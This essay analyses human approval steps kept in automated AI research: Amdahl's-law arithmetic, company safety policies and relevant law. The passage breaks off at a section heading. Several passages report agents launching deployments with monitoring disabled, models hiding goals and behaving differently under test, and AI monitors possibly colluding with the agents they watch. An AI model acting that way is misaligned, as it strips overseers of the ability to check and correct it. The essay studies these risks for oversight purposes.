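# Human approvals kept in AI research by choice: their effect on speed and their chances of lasting

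## What a human sign-off is and how one slow step limits a process

A human sign-off is a point where work may not continue until a named person or body approves it. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models, now leave most of their coding and a growing share of their research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. People still sign off on the largest decisions.

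Suppose that agents have prepared a large training run, in which a new model learns from data on a great many chips for weeks or months. They have written the training code, filtered the data, tried the recipe on small models and drafted a forecast of the cost. The run then waits three days because only the chief scientist may commit that much computing power, and she wants to read the forecast and question two colleagues first. If the preparation used to take a team sixty days, the wait was about a twentieth of the total, and nobody much minded it. If agents now do the preparation in six days, the same three-day wait is a third of the total.

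*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this kind of approval "authorization". It divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and divides decisions into setting a direction and authorizing. Authorizing means making a go/no-go decision on whether to start, scale, release, pause or stop something costly or hard to reverse. As of November 2026, companies had handed over less of the decision-making to AI than of the work or the review, and people still made the go/no-go decisions.

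Unlike most other human oversight of agents, a sign-off is designed to hold up work until a person approves it. At Anthropic, for instance, staff read a small sample of the agent transcripts that automated monitors have flagged, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's statement that they almost always do so within a week. This review may catch a problem, but it doesn't delay the agent, which has usually moved on by then.

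### Where approvals fall in the making of a model

The most detailed public list of AI research tasks comes from the research group Epoch AI. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entries are far too broad to describe AI research (one task for a computer scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software). Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier company, in six categories. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third gives examples of approvals a company could add at each stage.

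| Stage | What it covers | Approvals that could fall there |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Funding a line of research, scaling up a recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Accepting an experiment plan |
| Build | Code and datasets | Merging code into the shared codebase |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launching a large run, restarting a paused one |
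| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Accepting a safety finding |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Publishing a result |

The approvals that slow research most tend to come between stages. Under "Run", Epoch AI lists monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the service to users reliable, which are all hands-on tasks. The choice to launch is a "Decide" task that takes effect at "Run". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at that company, where people choose what the research should aim at, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

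OpenAI also sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by these six stages. Use grew in every stage between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision to launch takes a few lines of text, while the code behind it may take millions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Level 5 needs little or no human involvement. A task with a compulsory sign-off therefore stops at level 4 however good the AI becomes, so the scale partly measures what AI is permitted to do. Automation also creates approvals, because when a task reaches level 4, the person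 who used to do it becomes the person who approves it. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the list's ratings are subjective and that its tasks come from the way people do research now, so the list could miss the relevant work entirely if AI systems make progress by some other route. The list does give decisions their own category. An earlier six-part breakdown, which Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) take from a small study of researchers and engineers in *When AI Builds AI*, runs from creating hypotheses to studying other people's work and has no such category. Toner and colleagues also point out that a research organisation depends on raising money, hiring and buying hardware. A missing signature on a hardware contract can delay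 a training run, just as a missing signature on the run itself can.

### Two reasons why a person still does a task

A task is a capability bottleneck when people do it because AI systems cannot yet do it well enough. It is a reserved step when an AI system could do it as well, but people still do it because of policy, distrust or law. Pistillo and colleagues make much the same distinction when they count the handover of research to AI as complete only once agents have both the capability and the authority to do all of it.

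A usable test is whether the result would get worse if the AI system decided instead. If it would, the person is there for their ability. Otherwise, the company or the law has reserved the step for a human.

Anthropic has run something close to this test on small decisions. *When AI builds itself* reports on 129 moments in real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had done poorly by taking a detour. Anthropic showed its models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session had ended judged whose suggestion was better. The company's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Handing every such choice to the models that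 spring would have made many of the choices worse, so the models' capability was still a bottleneck, though a shrinking one. This fits Anthropic's view that large gaps remained in its models' judgment about goals.

A research system can also apply the test itself. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research pipeline with seven settings for human involvement, from none to approval of every stage. One intermediate setting pauses only for literature screening, experiment design and the final quality check. The paper argues that full automation lowers quality at the few points where expert judgment matters, while approving every step loses the gains from automation. The system also learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it, and to proceed without asking at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. This rule makes sense for capability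 bottlenecks, but it would remove every reserved step where the AI's proposals are good.

A clear example of a reserved step comes from a 2024 consensus statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Under this principle, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. There is no exception for a system that would do it well.

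Most real cases are less clear-cut. Small research choices come up many times a day, so a company can compare the person's choices with the model's. But it may approve only a few very large training runs a year, each unlike the last, and it never learns how a run it refused would have turned out.

Distrust makes the test harder still, because it is partly a judgment about capability. A company might believe that its model usually decides well and still fear that it will pursue a goal nobody gave it on some rare, important occasion. Average results cannot settle whether that fear is justified, and at present neither can direct tests of a model's goals. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. One could reasonably say that a model that decides well but might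 act against its developer is not "able" to do the job, since doing the job well includes reliably pursuing the company's goals.

Better performance at the task is enough to end a capability bottleneck, but a reserved step ends only when somebody changes the policy, comes to trust the system or amends the law. On that reading, an approval that rests on distrust of a model's goals counts as reserved, because it would not end just because the model got better at making the decision.

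From outside a company, a sign-off that is still needed looks the same as one kept by choice, because both put a person's name on the approval. A needed sign-off can become a chosen one without any visible change, when the model becomes good enough to do without it and the company keeps it anyway. Insiders and experts also disagree about which steps still need a person. At the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues found that participants disagreed about problems such as the trouble models then had with a mouse and keyboard, which one saw as a lasting bottleneck and another as a software problem that better tools would soon fix.

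### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) is an early account of how a slow step limits a process. Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future of computing lay in wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in ordinary use went on "housekeeping", or moving and arranging data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the 40%, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. He concluded that parallel processing could make computers at most five to seven times as fast.

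His paper contains no equations. Later writers turned the argument into a formula, now known as Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

Here *S* is the speedup of the whole process, the old total time divided by the new. The fraction *f* is the share of the old time spent on the part that hasn't become faster, and *s* is the factor by which everything else has. If the old total time is 1, the slow part still takes *f*, and the rest, which used to take 1 − *f*, now takes (1 − *f*)/*s*. The new total is therefore *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*, and *S* is 1 divided by that. As *s* grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and *S* approaches a ceiling of 1/*f*. Amdahl's housekeeping is a fifth of the work, so the ceiling is five.

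Saylor Academy, an online school, illustrates the law with a computer program in which one hour of work has to run in sequence and the other 95% can be spread over many processors. The program therefore takes twenty hours on one processor, and *f* is 0.05. If the other nineteen hours of work run ten times faster, they take 1.9 hours, for a total of 2.9 hours and a speedup of 6.9. If they run a hundred times faster, the total is 1.19 hours and the speedup is 16.8. At a thousand times faster, the speedup is 19.6. That last tenfold improvement saves only about ten minutes, and the program can't finish in under an hour however fast the parallel part becomes.

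The other way to read the formula is to fix *s* and vary how much of the process gets the benefit. Suppose that automation makes any step it touches a hundred times faster:

| Share of the original time automated | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

If a tool that is a hundred times faster automates half of a process, the whole process goes only about twice as fast. Automating 99% of it makes it about 50 times as fast, and automating the last 1% doubles that to 100. Each tenth of the original time that is automated saves about the same number of hours, but speedup is the old total divided by the time that remains. Cutting ten hours from a hundred therefore makes the process about 1.1 times as fast, while cutting ten from the last twenty makes it twice as fast.

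Frontier companies have already seen slow steps limit their work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear.

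A formula about processors must be applied to an organisation with care. The fraction *f* is a share of time, so it can't be found by counting tasks, because a single approval among sixty tasks might take an hour or a month. The formula also assumes that the slow part and the fast part never run at the same time. In a company, much of the work can happen in parallel, and a slow step delays the result only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the earliest possible finish. This affects how to interpret Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which Pistillo and colleagues cite as a sign of the human bottleneck. A single such session would run only 1.25 times as fast with infinitely fast agents. But when a researcher runs several sessions at once, some can work while others wait, so the research as a whole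 may lose much less time.

The formula also assumes the size of the job is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, acknowledges computer scientist John Gustafson's well-known reply that people given more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. In the paper's model, agents let a person get through more routine work in the same time, but the novel part of a task still has to go through one person, and this sets the limit. The model assumes this, and the paper's simulations only work out the consequences.

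In that model, the slow fraction is the work that is too new for the agents, which makes it a capability bottleneck. If a reserved step takes its place, the formula gives the same speedup, because it doesn't depend on why the step is slow. But *f* changes differently over time in the two cases. One forecast that Toner and colleagues set out is that Amdahl's law keeps AI progress manageable because some research activities resist automation. A rival forecast is that faster progress soon overcomes whatever bottlenecks remain. The rival forecast is a serious argument about capability bottlenecks, but it is much weaker for a reserved step, because a better model does not by itself remove a step that people have chosen to keep.

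How much the steps reserved for humans would limit the speedup therefore depends on how long they take and how much work can proceed around them. There is also reason to doubt that they would last. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step a company hands over speeds up the whole process by more than the one before. Dropping the last few approvals would then bring the largest gains in speed, which would make them the hardest to keep, especially for a company whose competitors have dropped theirs.

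## Which decisions people still hold, and whether policy, trust or law keeps them there

Most of the important human approvals at frontier companies in late 2026 rest on company policy or on distrust of the models, and almost none rest on law. Approvals that the law doesn't require are easier to end, since a research manager can drop a team's habit of asking first without telling anyone outside the team, while only a legislature can repeal a statute.

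### How far work, review and decisions have passed to AI

Agents have taken over most of the work of AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. Agents also generate and filter training data, and they supply the reward signal, the score from which a model in training learns which of its answers were good. At OpenAI, ag
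ents' running time overtook human working time only in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation, and by November the figure was 5.7. These ratios are a poor guide to how much of the research the agents did, because an agent can run all night on a job that a person would have dropped after an hour.

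Review has gone the same way, and people now read less than 0.01% of what agents do.

Decision-making is the part of AI research that has shifted least from people to agents, though agents have begun to make the more detailed choices about direction. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little beyond choosing the overall direction.

By August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research work had reached level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads". By definition, a person still approves the result of every level 4 task, but people give up the many small choices along the way, such as how to structure the code or which odd result to look into. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

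The rise to 26% doesn't support Pistillo and colleagues' view that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. Human approval is part of the figure's definition, and the scale's task list omits many of these decisions. As they point out, the list covers choices such as which experiment to run next or whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Their better argument for worrying about the figure is that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Such a line could produce repeated improvements with people only approving outputs, while the company-wide share stayed low.

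The public evidence on who makes go/no-go decisions is consistent but thin, and nearly all of it comes from the companies. Pistillo and colleagues attribute these decisions to senior staff and committees, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

An agent may also make a decision that people formally control. Pistillo and colleagues list decisions that a company might want to reserve for people, including approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, choosing which saved version of a model to build on, and weakening the oversight of agents. OpenAI has already disclosed cases in which its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Pistillo and colleagues find that it remains unclear which decisions any frontier company has committed to reserving for people however capable its agents become.

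### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, usually leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, staff draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify them. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. Afterwards, they share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors.

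Anthropic might judge the risk from the whole industry's models to be high, but argue that its own model adds little because competitors' similar models are already in use. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. Competition makes this argument the most tempting one, and the two executives can't accept it on their own. If it plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

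Approving a Risk Report is different from approving a training run. The reports come out on a schedule, and Anthropic may start using a risky new model internally between them. The next report must then discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within thirty days. Neither rule requires the work to wait. However, a separate clause makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The policy doesn't list those decisions, and the same officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

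One might expect the strictest rules on human approval to apply once AI does the research itself. The policy does have a threshold for that point. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It also counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The company then plans to:

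- carry out ambitious security projects
- log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for threats
- test its models' alignment systematically
- submit its Risk Reports to at least one outside reviewer

The reviewer publishes an opinion but can't block anything. Nothing in this plan reserves a decision for a person.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, the board must approve them in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. This is a real hurdle but not a high one, since Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections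 would set the pace.

The Trust is weaker than its place in the approval process suggests. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust's power to approve decisions therefore still depends on the consent of the people it is meant to check.

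Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents took on more of the research, though it didn't say which decisions. The statement appeared in a 2 November amendment to Anthropic's October 2026 S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic also said in the amendment that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

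Eight days later, a second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the filing and found that the company was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Pistillo and colleagues, who consulted their sources after that amendment, still report that Anthropic has not said which decisions it means. The policy doesn't specify them either, since the version that Anthropic listed as current on 2 December was the one from July. A company that tells investors it is considering a rule has not committed to adopting one.

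OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also puts the final decision with one executive. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executive whose decisions it governs also has a large say in what it requires.

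That framework has already changed how OpenAI does its research. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, and OpenAI responded by requiring staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. Work on other models continued. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who decided to restrict Astra.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) is less specific about who approves. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. For the levels that concern automated AI research, the company also requires this review for large-scale internal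 use. The added review matters because an automated researcher could do most of its work before anyone outside the company had access to it. Google DeepMind can revise the framework itself.

All three companies assign approvals to officers or committees. That puts a person's name on the decision, but an officer can follow the procedure by signing whatever an AI system recommends.

### Why a company might distrust a model that tests well

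Even if a model matched a company's best people on every available test of judgment, the company could still have good reason not to let it decide, because tests only show how a model behaves when tested. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models are getting better at hiding goals their developers did not intend, and at recognising tests and changing their behaviour when they do. A model with such a goal could make excellent decisions for months to keep the company's trust, then make a bad one when it mattered.

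Tests give only limited evidence of a model's reliability, even if it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it decides correctly in all 300 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A company can easily accept that rate when the model is choosing between two small experiments. It would be harder to accept if the model were approving the training of its own successor, because a single error could be disastrous and the company will never have 300 comparable decisions to test the model on.

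Mistakes in building the successor model are a special concern because they can spread to later models. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which agents with unintended goals influence both the training of the next model and the tests meant to catch problems in it. The next model inherits the goals, is more capable, and helps build the one after it. No company has reported a full cycle, so it remains a hypothesis. But a company that waited for clear proof might have to rely on tests that the agents had already compromised.

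Another reason to keep a person involved is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent introduces a serious flaw into one proposal in a hundred, and a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If their errors are independent, one proposal in a thousand passes review with a serious flaw. If the reviewer is a copy of the author and overlooks everything the author overlooked, it catches none of the flaws, and the rate stays at one in a hundred. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. A person who makes different mistakes can therefore improve the result even if they are worse than the model on average.

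This argument supports having a different reviewer, but not necessarily a human one. A model that another company trained on different data might also fail in different ways, and it would read much faster than a person. How much it would help depends on how similar the two models' errors are. A company could measure that similarity for ordinary coding mistakes, but hardly for hidden goals.

Misplaced trust does more harm when a decision can't be undone. A company can cancel a poor experiment, but once it has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that individual decisions could matter more as research speeds up, because approving the next model might bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify human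 control, because if people knew that a model shared their aims and decided better than they did, the irreversible decisions would be the most important ones to give it.

The case for keeping decisions with people therefore depends mainly on how well anyone can verify a model's aims. A reliable test of those aims would remove most of the worry about hidden goals, and a second, independently built model could then deal with many shared errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement with aligned models, and Anthropic writes in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

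There are also reasonable arguments for letting AI systems make these decisions. Chan and colleagues observe that more capable AI systems could make fewer errors than people. AI systems also leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that staff would never accept, so in these respects they would be easier to check than human decision-makers.

People can also misuse the decisions they keep. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, all companies in the industry adopt controls that bind even their chief executives and most privileged technical staff. Chan and colleagues fear that automation could leave a handful of people deciding whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few others in the company able to object. Requiring a human decision does not reduce this danger unless the rule also sets how many people must agree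 or gives someone independent a veto.

Distrust is also an unstable basis for an approval. A policy usually changes on a particular date, but trust can grow gradually with each good recommendation, without a formal decision. An engineer who has approved five hundred sound proposals may approve the next one without reading it. If the company then notices that the approvals never change anything, it has a reasonable argument for dropping them, even though the rare failure they were meant to catch may not have happened yet.

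### What the law requires

A law can hold someone responsible for a decision without requiring that person to make it. If a company must pay for the damage that its model causes, its executives may well want to approve each release. But the company would owe the same amount if an AI system had approved the release. Frontier AI laws mostly specify who is responsible for a decision, or what the company must publish about it, without specifying who must make it.

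California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company and explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The law doesn't require a human to make that decision or the developer to name the person responsible.

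The law can still give some force to a company's own rules, because a developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company's framework said that the chief executive approves every release, letting a model approve one instead would break the law. The company could legally make that change if it first revised the framework, and it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation. Rijo reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 17 billion dollars, or a million dollars roughly every eight minutes. Anthropic handles SB 53 compliance in separate documents, so the approval rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't automatically gain this legal backing.

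New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, likewise centres on written safety plans and incident reports. The bill the legislature first passed also required each large developer to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Such a person answers for whether the company follows its safety plan, but need not be the person who approves a training run. The governor signed the act under an agreement with the legislature that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

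The EU's AI Act comes nearer to requiring human decisions, though in other fields. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. For most of these systems, a person doesn't have to approve each decision. But the article does require human approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

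Article 14 does not cover the agents that do AI research, because developing AI models is not among the high-risk uses. The act also exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market, as well as systems and models built solely for scientific research. So Article 14 usually would not apply to a frontier company's decision to let agents design its next model. When the company puts its most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, other parts of the act require it to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't specify who inside the company must decide.

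The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signatories commit to giving the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each of their most capable models. Beyond this disclosure, they commit to proceeding only if they have determined that a model's serious risks are acceptable, and to assigning clear responsibility for those risks, including at management level. Under the code, a responsible manager could still rely on an AI system's judgment about whether a risk is acceptable.

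The strongest legal guarantee of a human decision comes from ordinary company law. Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, requires every director of a company to be a natural person, so any decision that a policy refers to the board must be voted on by humans. The company still chooses which decisions go to the board, and nothing prevents a director from voting as an AI system advises.

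Two bills in the US Congress would add emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Members of the House of Representatives introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues still treat them as proposals in November. The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal requirement for companies to have safety frameworks. The emergency powers would let an official stop something dangerous after learning about it, but they are not a sign-off, because a company wouldn't need the official's permission to start.

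Congress could also displace California's and New York's requirements without either state voting to repeal them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, that would have overridden a good deal of state law.

Even disclosure rules rarely cover who makes decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws largely do not require companies to report how far they have handed research over to AI. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended mandatory reporting on levels of automation. Voluntary accords and wider disclosure proposals may eventually provide some of the missing information, but for now outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish.

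### The decisions compared

The table covers the main decisions at frontier companies. A company can change most of these arrangements by itself, and several of them without having to tell the public.

| Decision | Who holds it | What keeps it there | How easily it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions and experiments to pursue | Researchers and their managers, with agents choosing more of the experiments | Partly the limits of AI judgment, partly habit | Very easily: a team can delegate more without a formal decision |
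| Whether to launch or scale up a large training run | Senior staff, such as a chief scientist | Company practice and distrust | Easily: management can change its practice privately |
| Whether to weaken the monitoring of agents | Staff, though agents have already disabled monitoring in some cases | Distrust and technical controls | Easily: someone with enough access can change the controls |
| Whether to accept a Risk Report at Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company policy | Fairly easily: the board must consult the Trust, vote and publish the change |
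| Whether to accept an Anthropic Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | The board and the Trust | Company policy, plus Delaware's rule that directors be human | Fairly easily: the board can change the policy, but cannot appoint an AI director |
| Whether to release an OpenAI model with High capability | The chief executive or a designated person, subject to reversal by the board | Company policy | Fairly easily: OpenAI can revise the framework through its own process |
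| Whether to release a Google DeepMind model that has reached a critical capability level | An internal governance body | Company policy | Fairly easily: Google DeepMind can revise the framework |
| Whether a company goes ahead despite serious risks under the EU code | The company, with responsibility assigned to managers | A voluntary code that supports compliance with EU law | Moderately: a company can leave the code, but its duties under the AI Act remain |
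| Whether to issue a federal emergency order under the pending bills | A cabinet secretary, if Congress passes either bill | Nothing yet | Congress would have to create the power first, and could repeal it only by passing another law |

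## How much a fixed approval slows automated research

Some approvals come up once in each round of research, however much work the round contains. A company that brings out a new model twice a year may need one decision to start the main training run and another to release the result. Each decision takes about as many days whether people or agents did the work leading up to it. (Review that grows with the amount of work, such as reading every change to the code, raises different problems.)

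### A 180-day research cycle

Suppose a research cycle takes 180 days, from the first experiments for a new model to its release, and all work stops for 3.6 of those days to wait for approvals. The approvals then take up 2% of the cycle, so *f* in Amdahl's law is 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

If agents do the other 176.4 days of work ten times faster, the work takes 17.6 days and the whole cycle 21.2 days, a speedup of 8.5. If they do it a hundred times faster, the work takes 1.8 days and the cycle 5.4 days, a speedup of 33.6. Faster agents can't raise the speedup above 50, because 180 divided by 3.6 is 50.

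To find what the company would gain by abolishing the approvals, divide the length of the cycle with them by its length without them:

$$\frac{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}{\frac{1-f}{s}} = 1 + \frac{fs}{1-f}$$

The table applies this formula to the same cycle, and to one in which approvals take 18 days, or 10%.

| Approvals | Speed of all other work | Length of cycle | Speedup | Speedup without approvals | Gain from abolition | Days a year spent waiting for approval |
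|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 days | 1x | 180 days | 1x | 1.02x | 2% | 7 |
| 3.6 days | 10x | 21.2 days | 8.5x | 10.2x | 20% | 62 |
| 3.6 days | 100x | 5.4 days | 33.6x | 102x | threefold | 245 |
| 18 days | 1x | 180 days | 1x | 1.1x | 11% | 37 |
| 18 days | 10x | 34.2 days | 5.3x | 11.1x | twofold | 192 |
| 18 days | 100x | 19.6 days | 9.2x | 111x | twelvefold | 335 |

In each of the first three rows, abolishing the approvals saves exactly 3.6 days per cycle, but the company could do more research in that time as its agents get faster. In 3.6 days it could do about 2% of a cycle's work at the original speed, and two cycles' worth at a hundred times that speed. The approvals also come more often, because the company completes 68 cycles a year at the higher speed instead of two. Waiting for them then takes up 245 days of the year, compared with a week at the original speed.

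Abolishing the approvals doubles the speed of research when *s* equals (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is 49 for the short approvals and 9 for the long ones. A rival without approvals would have the same advantage. Before automation, the short approvals took up 2% of research time, but a few model generations later that share is much larger, even though the approval process hasn't changed.

The example assumes that every cycle contains the same amount of research, but a company could do more research between approvals. If it did ten cycles' worth of work between one set of approvals and the next, the agents would need 17.6 days for the work at a hundred times the old speed, and the approvals would add 3.6 days to the whole batch. The speedup would be 85 instead of 33.6. However, each approval would cover ten times as much change, and a line of work the approver would have stopped would run ten times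 further before anyone looked at it. Batching also fails wherever later work depends on what the approver decides.

### How a reserved step differs from a missing skill

The arithmetic is the same when the bottleneck is a step that models lack the skill to do. But a company has several additional ways to shorten a step it has chosen to reserve for humans, and the two kinds of bottleneck end very differently.

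The length of a reserved step is a choice. A committee that meets once a week keeps a proposal waiting for three and a half days on average before anyone discusses it. Meeting daily would cut the average wait to half a day. If this reduced the approvals in the example from 3.6 days to 0.6, the speedup with agents a hundred times faster would rise from 33.6 to 76, and the same people would still make the decision. Naming deputies who can sign when the chief scientist is travelling would have a similar effect. I expect companies would find a lot of avoidable delay like this, since they had little reason to look for it while the wait was 2% of the cycle.

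Agents can also prepare the decision by drafting the case for and against a training run, doing the checks the approver usually asks for, and answering in seconds the questions she would otherwise take to colleagues. The remaining delay is the time she needs to understand the proposal, and cutting that time raises doubt about whether she is still making the decision.

Agents can also keep working provisionally while the approver decides. Suppose they start the next cycle as soon as they submit the last one. If they are ten times faster than people, the next round of work takes 17.6 days and the approver answers after 3.6, so the approval causes no delay and the speedup is 10.2, the same as with no approval. If they are a hundred times faster, they finish the next round in 1.8 days and then wait, because the approver is still busy with the previous one. Each cycle then takes 3.6 days, for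 a speedup of 50. With provisional work, the approval therefore causes no delay until the agents are about 49 times faster than people. Beyond that, the approver's 3.6 days determine the length of each cycle.

Refusals waste computing power but hardly any time, because the agents would otherwise have stood idle while they waited for a decision. If the approver turns down one proposal in ten, the agents throw away the work they built on it and start that round again, which brings the average cycle to 3.8 days and the speedup to about 48. Some steps can't be provisional, however. Even a trial release of a model's weights puts them in other people's hands, and if the danger lies in running a new model at all, agents can't run it while they wait for permission. A company can still carry on with everything else, as OpenAI did with its other models when it restricted Astra.

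The two cases differ most in how they end. If the slow step in the example were a missing skill, models might first take over half of it, which would raise the speedup from 33.6 to about 50, then three-quarters, which would raise it to about 68, and so on towards 102. That needn't be smooth, because a new model can be much better than the last, but each gain has to wait for an improvement in the models. If the step is a reserved one, the speedup goes from 33.6 to 102 on the day the company drops the rule, with the same models and the same staff. (If an AI system makes the decision at a hundred times human speed, instead of nobody making it, the figure is 100.)

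Until then, the approvals hold back a growing speedup that outsiders can't see. If the agents improve from a hundred to a thousand times human speed while the approvals stay in place, the company's speedup rises only from 33.6 to 48. Anyone watching the pace of its releases would conclude that progress in automation had nearly stopped. Removing the approvals at that point would multiply the pace of research by 21.

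The jump would be immediate only if the company had enough chips to support it. At a hundred times human speed, agents that used to work for a third of the year would now work all of it, and they would need about three times as much computing power over the year to run themselves and their experiments. At a thousand times, they would go from working about a twentieth of the year to working all of it, and they would need about 21 times as much. A sensible company would already be using those chips for something else, so it would first have to reassign them.

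### Training runs and other steps that agents cannot hurry

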